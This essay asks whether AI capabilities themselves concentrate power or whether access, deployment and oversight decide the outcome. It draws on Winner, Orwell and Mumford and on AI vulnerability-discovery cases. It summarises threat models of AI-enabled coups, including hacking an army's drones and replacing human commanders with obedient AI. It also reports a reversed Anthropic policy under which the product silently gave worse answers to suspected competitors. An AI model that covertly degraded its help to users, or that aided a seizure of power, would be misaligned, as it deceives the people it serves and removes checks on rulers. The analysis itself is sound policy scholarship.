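# Whether AI capabilities themselves concentrate power, or only access to them and the way they are deployed

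## The question and its terms

People working in AI governance worry that artificial intelligence will concentrate power, letting a few people, companies or governments take a much larger share than they have now. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, ranks this among the world's most pressing problems, while admitting high uncertainty about its scope and possible solutions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 on 24 risks from AI. The experts put power centralization among the five most severe, and gave it a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years even if people took pragmatic countermeasures.

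One response to the worry is for developers to speed up AI capabilities that spread power or guard against its abuse, and hold back those that concentrate it. This makes sense only if the capabilities themselves tend to concentrate power. The tendency might instead come from the terms on which people get access to them, or from a combination of the two.

Finding flaws in software is a good first case because AI systems now do it well and much depends on who does it. In mid-October 2026 a team at OpenAI set AI agents to work on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* that the agents first picked out the roughly 7% of the code that matters for security and that an ordinary user can reach. Within 12 hours they found 2,308 possible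 bugs, and other agents reproduced 1,724 of these on isolated machines. The agents eventually built working attacks on 948 distinct flaws, each of which gives an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of about $1,280 per flaw. They also wrote a patch for every one. OpenAI titled its own account *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which describes the result for a defender who releases the patches. Someone who withheld them could use the same flaws to take control of other people's machines.

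If only one security service can find unknown flaws in software, it can break into the servers of foreign governments and, at home, the phones of journalists and opposition politicians. Its targets can't repair flaws they don't know about. But if everyone who maintains software has the same skill, they can find and fix the flaws in their own code, and the service loses some of its ways in.

Real cases fall between these two. Anthropic limited its flaw-finding model Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, including the US National Security Agency, according to Axios' *Scoop* of 19 April 2026. The agency reportedly used the model for hacking (Semafor, *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*), while the country's civilian cyber-defence agency had no access to it (Axios, *Scoop*, 21 April 2026). At the other end, a reporter with no coding experience found a critical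 flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites run, using two free AI models over six hours (Otto, 2026, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*).

### Capability and setting

A *capability* is what an AI system can do when someone runs it and asks, such as finding flaws in software. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats capability as technological potential whose consequences depend on the organisations, markets and governance around it. Nobody in this debate disputes that a capability is potential, but they disagree about whether its consequences depend entirely on its surroundings, so the definition here leaves that open.

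*Access* covers who can use a capability, how early, at what cost and with which restrictions. Access is *exclusive* when one person or small group can use the capability and rivals cannot. *Differential access* means giving chosen users, such as defenders of computer systems, earlier or fuller use than others get. *Open weights* are model files that anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The *diffusion lag* is the time from a capability's first appearance to its wide availability, which determines how long exclusive access can last without further effort. Semafor put the best open models less than a year behind the frontier.

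The same technology can concentrate power or spread it, depending on access. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (2025) argues that unequal access to automated engineering could widen existing gaps in who is able to innovate, while cheap access could narrow them.

*Deployment* is the task and institution in which someone uses a capability. A hospital's IT department and an intelligence agency may hold identical licences for the same model and use it very differently. Writers on the subject often treat access and deployment as one thing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), a scheme for building crisis scenarios, uses a single axis for how concentrated "the deployment or access" of a capability is. It has separate axes for the actor's intent, whether the actor has authority to use the capability in that way, and whether a human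 approves the decisive action. The combined axis is adequate for generating scenarios, but it obscures a case that matters here, in which every citizen can use a model but only the government can run it over everybody's mail.

*Oversight* is the power of others to see, contest, stop or punish a use of the capability. A court that must approve each intrusion has this power, and so does a newspaper that can find out about it afterwards. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, because safety depends heavily on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. Access, deployment and oversight together make up the *setting* of a capability.

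### Power, and how to measure its concentration

*Power* here means the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, or to settle outcomes against their will. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and argues that some AI systems now wield power themselves, alongside people, states and firms. *Power concentration* is a rise in the share of power that the strongest actor or few actors hold. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) deals with the extreme case, in which very few people hold power and most are disempowered.

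Because the definition is about shares, a capability can make everyone more able without concentrating power. If every software maintainer and every intruder improves by the same factor, their shares may well stay the same.

There are two obvious ways to put a number on it. The simple one is the strongest actor's share. The other is an index over all the shares, and the usual choice is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to judge how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squared shares:

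H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1/*n* when *n* actors have equal shares and 1 when a single actor has everything. Squaring the shares gives larger ones more weight.

The top share and H can move in opposite directions. If one actor holds half of all power and five others hold a tenth each, the top share is 0.50 and H is 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.30. Suppose a new capability then lets one of the five catch up with the leader, leaving two actors with 45% each and a third with the remaining 10%. The top share falls to 0.45, but H rises to about 0.42. Someone who fears a single dictator will see this as an improvement, while someone who fears a cartel will not. A claim that a capability "concentrates power" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker specifies which measure they mean.

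Concentration also has to be measured within a specified population. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers concentration within countries and between them, and the two can move in opposite directions. A flaw-finding model that lets a small state's security service match a large state's makes power more even among states, but it may also leave the small state's citizens weaker against their own government.

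Power has no common unit, though all this arithmetic assumes one. Market shares can be added up in dollars, but no similar unit covers an army, a search engine and a central bank. To get around this, *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a compound score for actors in the AI industry, built from the bases, means, scope and degree of their power. A panel of experts would decide the index's exact form and content. The formulas are therefore more useful for keeping an argument clear than for producing precise figures.

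### Concentrated AI is not yet concentrated power

People also describe AI itself as concentrated, in at least three senses that the essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* distinguishes. *Development* is concentrated when a few organisations build most of the leading models, which can be measured by the top developers' share of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs. *Supply* is concentrated when a few firms run the models and sell the service. *Control* is concentrated when a few people decide what the systems do. In the extreme case, all major systems obey a single president.

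The essay treats development, supply and control as varying independently. A handful of developers could license their models to hundreds of hosting firms, or a handful of hosting firms could serve billions of customers who each set their own tasks. Its author judged that development was becoming concentrated, that supply was probably consolidating, and that control was still fairly diffuse. People who disagree about whether AI is centralised may therefore each be right about a different one of the three.

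A commenter objected that the three form a chain, because whoever dominates development or supply can cut everyone else off at the decisive moment, so control stays diffuse only as long as the owners allow it. The author replied that Amazon could in principle seize the servers it rents out, but it depends on its customers' fees and cannot use all that hardware itself, so in practice the customers decide what runs. Contracts and law could protect AI users as they protect bank depositors. The author conceded that control might prove more concentrated than it looked, for instance if a government could nationalise the companies at will.

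The concession is larger than it sounds, because customers' fees restrain a supplier only while it wants to stay in business, and people worry most about cases in which the supplier, or a state backing it, no longer cares about that. The distinction still describes who decides what at a given time, but the commenter's chain is a safer guide to who would decide in a crisis.

Whether concentrated development, supply or control of AI also concentrates power depends on the systems' capabilities and what people can do with them. One firm could develop, supply and control every AI system in the world and still have little power if the systems were good only at chess.

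### Differential technological development

The idea of sorting technologies to influence the order in which they arrive goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) argues that if a technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop people from developing it in a world of many independent powers. An imperfect ban is enough for some technologies, but not for a self-replicating weapon, where a single breach could end humanity. Bostrom argued that people can still affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He gave the name *differential technological development* to the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others.

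The order in which technologies arrive matters because a weapon may come before the defence against it. If the weapon arrives in year 10 and the defence in year 15, the world is exposed for five years. Bringing the defence forward by three years, or delaying the weapon by three, cuts the exposure to two years, though both technologies still arrive. Bostrom, for example, wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could attack with it, and vaccines and sensors ahead of biological weapons.

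Even in this first statement, he treated the effects of a technology as depending partly on who owns it. He wrote that advances that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security unless "countries we identify as responsible" make them, in which case they are an advantage. He also recommended surveillance technology because it would make rules easier to enforce, but conceded in a footnote that dictatorial regimes could use it too. His remedy was for citizens to be able to watch the agencies that watch them, so in the terms above, he recommended a capability on condition of a certain kind of oversight.

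Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for governments, research funders and companies. Their precedent was climate policy, where states have favoured low-emission technologies over high-emission ones. They proposed delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it: defensive technologies, such as vaccines; safety technologies, such as reactor containment systems; and substitutes, such as solar panels in place of coal plants. A later version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), renames the principle and also allows for halting a risky technology outright.

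Anyone who applies the principle must be able to foresee, or at least recognise, what a technology will do, and to change its timing relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible. A funder who cannot tell which technologies increase a risk does not know which to delay. Coal and solar power are easy to classify, because a coal plant emits carbon whoever owns it. Automated flaw discovery is harder to classify when the risk is power concentration, because the same process can produce both attacks and patches, as it did in the OpenAI run, which produced 948 of each. Whether anyone can classify technologies well enough to act on the result depends on what they are classifying.

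### What the label attaches to

The disputed term is *power-concentrating capability*, which means a capability that supposedly concentrates power by its nature or tendency. People use this term and similar ones for three different things.

The claim that AI capabilities concentrate power can be about a particular skill, such as finding software flaws. It then describes a tendency, so a few counterexamples don't refute it, just as they don't refute the claim that smoking causes cancer. The claim about the skill fails if the skill concentrates power in some ordinary settings and disperses it in others. Saeri and colleagues distinguish the inherent danger of capabilities such as persuasion and cyber-offence from the harm people do by deliberately using AI as a weapon, though they grant that the two overlap.

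The claim can also be about a skill in a particular setting, such as flaw discovery in the hands of one security service that answers to no court. We can test such a claim by comparing the same institutions with and without the skill. The "power-concentrating mechanisms" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* are mostly of this type. One is a military that AI runs and controls, which could make a coup more likely. This mechanism involves an army and a chain of command as well as a skill.

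The label can also apply to a particular use, such as a break-in at an opposition party's headquarters in the week before an election. Such claims are the easiest to establish but the least informative for a research funder, because people can use almost any tool, including the telephone, for such a purpose. Law often works close to this level. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that the main risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act depend on the context in which a system is used, not on its capabilities. They complain that scrutiny therefore comes only after developers have settled what the system can do.

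Much of the disagreement over power-concentrating capabilities comes from people confusing a capability with access to it or the way it is deployed. For example, someone describes a frightening use of a capability and concludes that developers should not build it.

The question can now take an exact form. Let C be the concentration of power on whichever measure one prefers, *k* a capability and *s* a setting. The effect of the capability in that setting is the difference it makes:

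Δ(*k*, *s*) = C(with *k*, in *s*) − C(without *k*, in *s*)

A positive Δ means the capability concentrates power in a given setting, and a negative Δ means it spreads power. The question is whether any capability has a positive Δ in every setting likely to arise. If one does, a developer could label it as concentrating power before knowing who would use it, for what purpose, and under whose oversight.

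There are three main answers. The first is that access, not the capability itself, determines the effect, so Δ is positive when a few people can use a capability and negative or near zero when many can. The second is that some capabilities concentrate power no matter who holds them, so Δ stays positive even after access has spread. The third is that the effect depends on the capability and the setting together, so neither a list of capabilities nor a rule about access is enough to predict it.

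## The view that access decides, not the capability

The first answer applies an old idea about machines to AI. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner writes that people who blame a technology for its political effects are often told to look instead at the social or economic system around it. He finds "an obvious wisdom" in this advice, because people who write about the impact of computers often forget to ask who developed them, who uses them and why. But he adds that, taken literally, the advice implies that technical things don't matter at all.

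Most people who think access decides the effect of AI capabilities can still agree that a capability affects how much power shifts. They claim that the direction of the shift depends on who has the capability.

### Are tools neutral?

Philosophers discuss a related claim, the *value-neutrality thesis*, which holds that only the uses of a technology are good or bad, not the technology itself. Many people take this for granted. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) cites a remark attributed to Noam Chomsky that a hammer doesn't care whether someone builds a house with it or crushes a skull. It also cites the mathematician Hannah Fry's point that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

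Few philosophers have defended the thesis at length, but Joseph Pitt did so in 2014. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates what they do. He argues that if an artifact contained values, we should be able to find them by examining it, and we can't. His test case is a set of road bridges near New York. Winner had argued that the planner Robert Moses built them too low for buses, to keep poor and black people away from a public beach (historians dispute the story). In a response quoted in Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt asks where on the blueprint the racism is. He sees numbers for the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing that marks either as a value. He concludes that the values are in the people who made the decisions.

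Pitt had already applied this idea to the contraceptive pill. Four philosophers had argued that the pill has norms built into it because it altered the power relation between men and women. Pitt (2004), in *Ethical Colonialism*, replied that a Catholic researcher had developed the pill to regulate women's cycles so that those struggling to conceive could have more children. Any norms in the pill would then be those of a male-dominated tradition, but women used it to have fewer children.

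According to Miller, most philosophers of technology reject the thesis. Heyndels argues that Pitt treats artifacts as mere physical objects, when they also have functions that we can discover by investigation. The function of spikes on a city bench, for example, is to stop homeless people from sleeping there. Miller proposes a test: an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if the function requires certain physical features, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. The spikes pass this test, but an AI system that finds software flaws does not, because repairing the flaws is another good reason to want one. Failing the test doesn't prove that the system is neutral, since Miller offers only a sufficient condition. Still, someone can think Pitt is wrong about benches and also doubt that a system for finding flaws is inherently political.

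Pitt's thesis is about values, but a technology can shift power without anyone wanting it to. Winner describes a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew substantially. Two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the original developers had no desire to concentrate the industry. Even if Pitt is right that the harvester contains no values, the industry would be just as concentrated. A defender of the access view would argue that small growers could not afford the machine. That argument supports the access view better than Pitt's does, because it is about effects.

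### The swap argument

The argument from effects is usually implicit. Here it is in steps, with flaw discovery as the example and Δ as the change in power concentration that a capability makes in a given setting:

1. Start with a setting in which the capability concentrates power. One security service can find unknown flaws in software and nobody else can, so Δ is positive.
2. Keep the capability and the institutions the same, but change the holder. The people who maintain the software now have the capability and the service doesn't.
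3. Measure the effect again. The maintainers repair the flaws that the service used to exploit, the service loses some of its power, and Δ is negative.
4. The capability was the same both times, so it can't explain why the sign changed. Only the holder was different.
5. The direction of the effect therefore depends on access, and is not a property of the capability.

The history of encryption comes close to a case in which access changed while the capability stayed the same. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount how the US government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed mandatory backdoors so that it could always read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually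 undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A government that has strong encryption to itself can keep its own secrets while reading everyone else's. Once everyone has the same encryption, the government finds it much harder to read other people's secrets.

Kapoor and Narayanan also discuss earlier tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, these tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them for free. They became mainly defensive because defenders also had them and had deeper access to the systems they were testing. This is good evidence that wide access to flaw discovery can favour defenders, but weaker evidence that the change will be painless. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that in the early years of the internet 15-year-olds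 could bring down leading shopping sites, and that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

### How writers on AI use the argument

In an interview with Dickinson (2025), *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls AI "a power-enhancing technology" that could enhance democracy in a democracy and authoritarianism in the hands of an authoritarian. Schneier and Sanders give examples on both sides in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*. In 2024, challengers to sitting members of the US Congress used AI to make personalised phone calls, write blog posts and produce podcasts on a scale previously possible only for well-funded campaigns. Officials in Ohio have used AI to revise the state's whole administrative code and delete millions of words they considered unnecessary. Schneier and Sanders point out that a government could use the same technology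 to purge rules that protect people it doesn't care about.

*AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), attributes the outcome to who controls the technology, who sets the rules for its use and who can contest those rules. It opens with an invented resident of a capital city who welcomes AI-powered cameras because they promise less traffic and faster ambulances. During a peaceful protest, the same cameras identify and track the participants. The story illustrates the maxim Winner discusses well, but access doesn't decide the effect here, because nobody new gets hold of the cameras. Their use changes, and the protesters apparently have no way to stop it. People who say that "it depends who uses it" often mean access, deployment and oversight together, and so support a broader claim than the one they state.

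In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list capabilities that would help with a coup: weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber-offence. They are worried about exclusive access to these capabilities. They write that if everyone had them, a small group would still struggle to take over, because different actors could keep each other in check.

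One of their scenarios shows why exclusive access matters. Suppose an army relies on large numbers of autonomous robots and drones. A group whose AI is far better at hacking than anyone else's finds flaws in many of these systems at once, disables some and takes control of others. The group may not need them all, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening. The plan depends on the group's lead, because if the army's engineers had the same AI, they could look for the same flaws and repair them before the attack.

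Davidson and his co-authors don't apply this reasoning to everything AI can do. They treat an AI workforce loyal to a single leader as a separate danger, and they expect access to the best systems to narrow. They also make their claim about universal access in a single sentence, without a model or a historical case to support it. The claim is only that a small group would still find a coup hard, so even if it is true, universal access might just leave power distributed as it was before. The access view allows for this, since under that view Δ is negative *or near zero* when many people have a capability, but some advocates of openness hope for more.

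Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, goes further and argues that restricting access for the sake of safety creates the concentration of power we should fear. In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he understands why this makes people want to centralise access. But someone then has to decide who gets access, and he thinks a handful of private companies are ending up choosing who can work at the frontier and which research is permissible.

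Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which the company's product could give worse answers, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski's main complaint is that the company assumed the decision was its to make, whether or not it decided well. The complaint is reasonable, because a company that can secretly weaken its rivals' tools has power over them even when it chooses not to do so.

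Konwinski's historical model is the internet. Telecom and computing companies had every incentive to make it a closed system, he writes, but people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols and a web that anyone could build on without permission. The comparison supports him less than he thinks, because the internet's openness evidently didn't prevent concentration in AI. By his own account, the open internet produced the cloud computing industry and the training data behind today's AI, and a few closed companies now control the AI frontier.

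Konwinski proposes a "research commons" with public and philanthropic money, frontier-scale computing power and access to state-of-the-art models, though he admits that it could not match the budgets of the largest labs. This would let more people build and study advanced AI. It would do less for a journalist whose phone a security service is trying to break into, unless the commons also turned its research into defences she could use. Konwinski says he doesn't want unconditional openness, but he doesn't explain which capabilities he would withhold. Deciding that would require sorting capabilities by how dangerous they are.

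Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar conclusion but worry mainly about governments. Governments have been able to restrict nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that is serious about keeping a capability scarce would therefore have to license models, restrict open weights and limit what companies sell. As new capabilities appeared, it would need still more control over what people may build and publish. The argument is strongest against permanent restrictions. Delaying release for a few months so that defenders can prepare requires far less control, and Kapoor and Narayanan count voluntary testing before release among the milder measures.

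### Does the swap argument work?

The swap argument shows that a capability isn't sufficient to concentrate power. If flaw discovery spreads power when software maintainers have it, it doesn't concentrate power in every setting. The same is probably true of many other skills.

But the fourth step doesn't show that the capability is irrelevant. We can run the swap the other way, keeping the same security service but replacing its exclusive flaw-finding system with an exclusive chess program. Its power over journalists and foreign governments then falls back to what it was. The holder was the same both times, so by the reasoning of step 4 the holder can't explain the difference. Each swap shows that what we changed matters, without showing that what we kept fixed doesn't.

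The third step is also a factual claim, and it has to be true of each capability separately. Schneier worries that AI will let governments spy on conversations en masse, because they will no longer need people to listen. Even if every citizen had an AI that could understand recorded phone calls, only the government would have the recordings, so wide access may do little to reverse the effect in this case.

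Automated government is another awkward case for the access view, even as described by Schneier and Sanders, who otherwise defend that view. They write that AI itself poses no inherent threat to citizens, but in the same essay they write that automation by its nature gives people at the top of a hierarchy more control over what happens lower down. A new president may spend years trying to get a large civil service to do what she wants, but she can easily change the instructions of an AI model that does its work. If a liberal president replaced an authoritarian one, the policies would change completely, but power would be just as concentrated, because she would still have more control over the administration than presidents did before automation. Schneier's remark that AI could enhance either democracy or authoritarianism conflates what power is used for with how concentrated it is.

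Even where the swap reverses the effect, capabilities can differ in how likely they are to concentrate power. The technology-ethics institute IEET published an essay arguing similarly that a gun needs someone to fire it, but its presence greatly raises the chance of one kind of killing.

A little arithmetic makes this precise. Suppose a capability raises the strongest actor's share of power by *a* when access is exclusive, and lowers it by *b* when access is wide. If the probability of exclusive access is *q*, the expected effect is:

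*qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*

This is positive when *q* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). In an invented example, flaw discovery raises the top share by 0.12 under exclusive access and lowers it by 0.04 under wide access, so it concentrates power on average if the chance of exclusive access is above 25%. If machine translation raises the share by 0.01 under exclusive access and lowers it by 0.03 under wide access, the threshold is 75%. Both capabilities pass the swap test because their effects change direction when access changes. But if each has an even chance of ending up under exclusive access, flaw discovery raises the top share by 0.04 on average and translation lowers it by 0.01. Someone can therefore accept the swap argument for both and still say that flaw discovery tends to concentrate power and translation doesn't.

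A defender of the access view can accept all of this and still argue that "power-concentrating" is not a useful label for a capability if the tendency depends wholly on the setting. The expected effect depends on *q*, which is a fact about access. If we know who will have flaw discovery, we should look at that directly, and the label adds nothing. If we don't know, people who use the label are guessing about access, perhaps without noticing.

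The reply is especially good when a developer applies the label, because developers partly determine *q*. A company that calls flaw discovery power-concentrating because few people will have it is partly predicting its own decision. If it then restricts the capability to a few trusted users because of the label, it raises *q* and helps make the prediction come true. Konwinski's complaint is a specific case of this argument.

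A developer who doesn't know *q*, however, can still care about *a* and *b*.

The reply fails only if the effect depends on something besides access. In the example, the effect also depends on the capability, since exclusive access to flaw discovery raises the top share twelve times as much as exclusive access to translation. A developer with limited time should therefore worry much more about who gets the flaw-finding system, but this is not yet a reason to leave it unbuilt. Davidson and his co-authors likewise recommend that developers share the capabilities on their list with several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone.

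## The view that some capabilities concentrate power whoever holds them

Some people think that certain capabilities strengthen those who are already strong, even when everyone can use them. If so, sharing such a capability among several parties wouldn't help, because the danger doesn't come from one of them having it alone. People first developed this idea about weapons and factories, long before AI.

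### Costly weapons and obedient machines

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, the novelist George Orwell complained that newspapers were explaining protons and neutrons but ignoring what he considered the most important question, how hard the bomb is to make. He proposed, as a rule with exceptions, that despots tend to rule when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers "inherently tyrannical" and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades "inherently democratic".

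Orwell thought the musket made the American and French revolutions possible because it worked fairly well and people could make it almost anywhere. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but dozens of countries produced it and people could smuggle it, so Boers, Bulgarians and Moroccans could fight for their independence. After that, each advance favoured the state. By 1939 only five countries could wage war on a grand scale, and by 1945 only three.

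Orwell's rule is about cost, which matters because it determines who can have a weapon, although his word "inherently" suggests that the weapon has its effect whoever holds it. He thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, though it might also have plunged the world back into barbarism. Someone who thinks access decides everything can agree with this. Orwell adds only that governments can't always choose who gets access, because they can't make a battleship cheap by passing a law. He also recalled that people had expected the aeroplane to abolish frontiers and radio to bring nations together, and that both had done the opposite, which is a reason to be cautious about his own rule.

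The American critic Lewis Mumford (1964) described a different mechanism in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*. He thought two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Stone Age. The democratic kind is small in scale and stays under the direction of the craftsman or farmer who uses it. The authoritarian kind began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into labour gangs, armies and bureaucracies. Mumford regarded these organisations as machines with human parts. They could build pyramids, but they broke down when a link in the chain of command was missing. Even the Romans found it expedient to leave conquered peoples considerable local autonomy once they had collected their taxes.

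Mumford argued that automation has removed this weakness, because the system no longer depends on "resistant, sometimes actively disobedient" human parts with purposes of their own. Most of the later argument about AI develops this claim in more detail.

Mumford also explained why sharing out a technology's benefits might still leave very few people with any say in how it runs. Modern technology offers everyone food, housing, transport and entertainment in quantities that even a privileged few hardly had in the past. He called this a "magnificent bribe" because people get the goods only if they accept whatever the system provides.

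However, he wrote that the danger to democracy doesn't come from any specific discovery or electronic device, and that the compulsions behind authoritarian technology are older than the wheel. His two categories describe whole ways of organising production, so they would be little help to a developer deciding whether to build a particular system.

### Which technologies are political in themselves?

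Winner distinguished technologies that people can design or arrange in politically different ways from those that allow no such choice.

His clearest example of a political choice about machinery is from Chicago in the mid-1880s, when the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders. McCormick spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then they had helped him destroy the union. Another owner could have bought the same machines and kept the union.

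The tomato harvester is harder to classify. Winner writes that its size and cost made it compatible only with highly concentrated farming, which sounds like a claim about the machine itself. But he then groups it with his flexible examples, technologies for which one can imagine a similar device with very different political consequences.

Both descriptions are right, because the harvester harmed two groups in different ways. Small growers lost out because they couldn't afford it, and wider access, through a cheaper model or one shared by a cooperative, might have saved many of them. Farm workers lost an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s because the machine did their work. Wider access would not have saved those jobs and might have eliminated them sooner.

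For technologies that leave less choice, Winner distinguishes two claims. The stronger is that a technology *requires* a certain kind of authority, in the practical sense in which a car requires wheels. Friedrich Engels made such a claim against the anarchists in 1872, arguing that even if workers owned the cotton mills, they would have to keep the hours that the steam engine set and obey whoever coordinated the work. The weaker claim is that a technology is *strongly compatible* with certain political relationships. Advocates of solar power have said that it suits a democratic society because communities can run it themselves, but not that it needs democracy to work.

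Winner reports that many large technical systems have worked well under central, hierarchical management. This is evidence that the systems are compatible with such management. To show that they require it, one would also have to rule out alternatives, and people who favour worker control point to assembly teams in Swedish car factories and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia.

Winner also separates conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. His example of a technology that requires authority is the atom bomb, which he argues is so lethal that any state that has one must keep it under a rigid chain of command, whatever the state's politics. But this is a claim about how the people in charge of the bomb must work together. Britain, France and the United States have had nuclear weapons for decades and still hold elections. Winner writes that democracies must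 try to keep the habits of nuclear command from spreading into public life, which assumes they might succeed.

The security needed inside a plutonium industry might affect everyone outside it. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and in the 1970s people proposed recycling it as fuel. A terrorist could steal it, so the authorities would want background checks, informers and wiretaps, and perhaps martial law if any went missing. Winner cites the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who expected growing pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. Winner grants that none of this is strictly necessary, but the case for central power would grow stronger as more people used plutonium. Wide access to a dangerous technology can therefore concentrate power through the state's response to it.

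Even Winner, the philosopher most associated with the idea that artifacts can be political, thought that context mattered. He doubted that solar power was inherently democratic, and thought its effects would depend on the hardware and on the institutions that delivered the energy. He also pointed out that a ship may need a captain and an obedient crew at sea but only a caretaker in dock.

### What survives the objection to the bridges

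Winner's best-known example, Robert Moses' low bridges over Long Island's parkways, is also his weakest. In *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges traced the evidence that Moses had a racist motive to two interviews in a biography of him. American parkways generally banned buses and lorries, so higher bridges would not have let the buses in. Black families could also reach the Long Island beaches by other routes, yet Jones Beach, the beach in the story, stayed white.

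The planning historian Thomas Campanella had long doubted the story too, as he writes in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. But he compared the original bridges on one of Moses' parkways with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that Moses' were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. This makes the motive more believable but changes little about the effect, because the ban already kept the buses out. The low bridges would have mattered most if a later government had lifted the ban, since repealing a rule is much easier than raising two hundred bridges.

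Giving up the bridge example does little to weaken the idea that some technologies are inherently political, because Winner used it to illustrate a design choice. Joerges notes that Winner treats inherently political technologies separately, but Joerges's objection extends beyond the bridges. In *Scams cannot be busted*, a reply to critics, Joerges (1999) writes that he doubts what Winner asserts about technical artifacts in every case. He thinks power lies in authorisation, meaning the rules about who may use a thing and the people with standing to speak for it.

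This explains the parkways well, because a rule kept buses off them. It explains the harvester less well, because the machine does the pickers' work whoever has authority over it. Authorisation also works only if people act on it. A ban on buses would have no effect if police officers stopped enforcing it and drivers stopped obeying it. The main argument about AI starts from this dependence on people.

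### The argument from replaced cooperation

A ruler who gives an order usually needs many other people to carry it out. The argument that AI concentrates power whoever holds it has five steps:

1. Rulers depend on other people. They need soldiers to use force, officials to run the state, and workers to produce what the state taxes.
2. These people can refuse. They can desert, strike, resign or leak, and rulers who expect this have to take their wishes into account. The people therefore have some power, even under a dictator.
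3. AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and workers lets a ruler replace them.
4. Once the ruler no longer needs them, their refusal costs nothing. They lose power and the ruler gains it.
5. Giving everyone the same AI doesn't restore the refusal. A former soldier may have an excellent AI model at home, but the army still doesn't need him.

The first four steps resemble what happened to the tomato pickers. The fifth separates this argument from the access view. In the earlier swap, giving flaw-finding AI to software maintainers helped them repair the flaws that a security service was exploiting, but here the ruler isn't exploiting a flaw that the former soldier could repair.

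A hypothetical example shows how much refusal can matter. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If obedient AI systems replace five of them, the chance rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If AI replaces all ten, the chance is 100%, because no one is left who might refuse.

Real commanders don't decide independently. According to Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, military coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to democratic institutions. If commanders tend to obey or refuse together, the chance that all ten obey is higher than 3% even without AI, so AI raises it by less. History also suggests that refusal is an unreliable check, since human soldiers and officials have carried out many atrocities, but even an unreliable check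 may matter a lot if a coup has to get past it.

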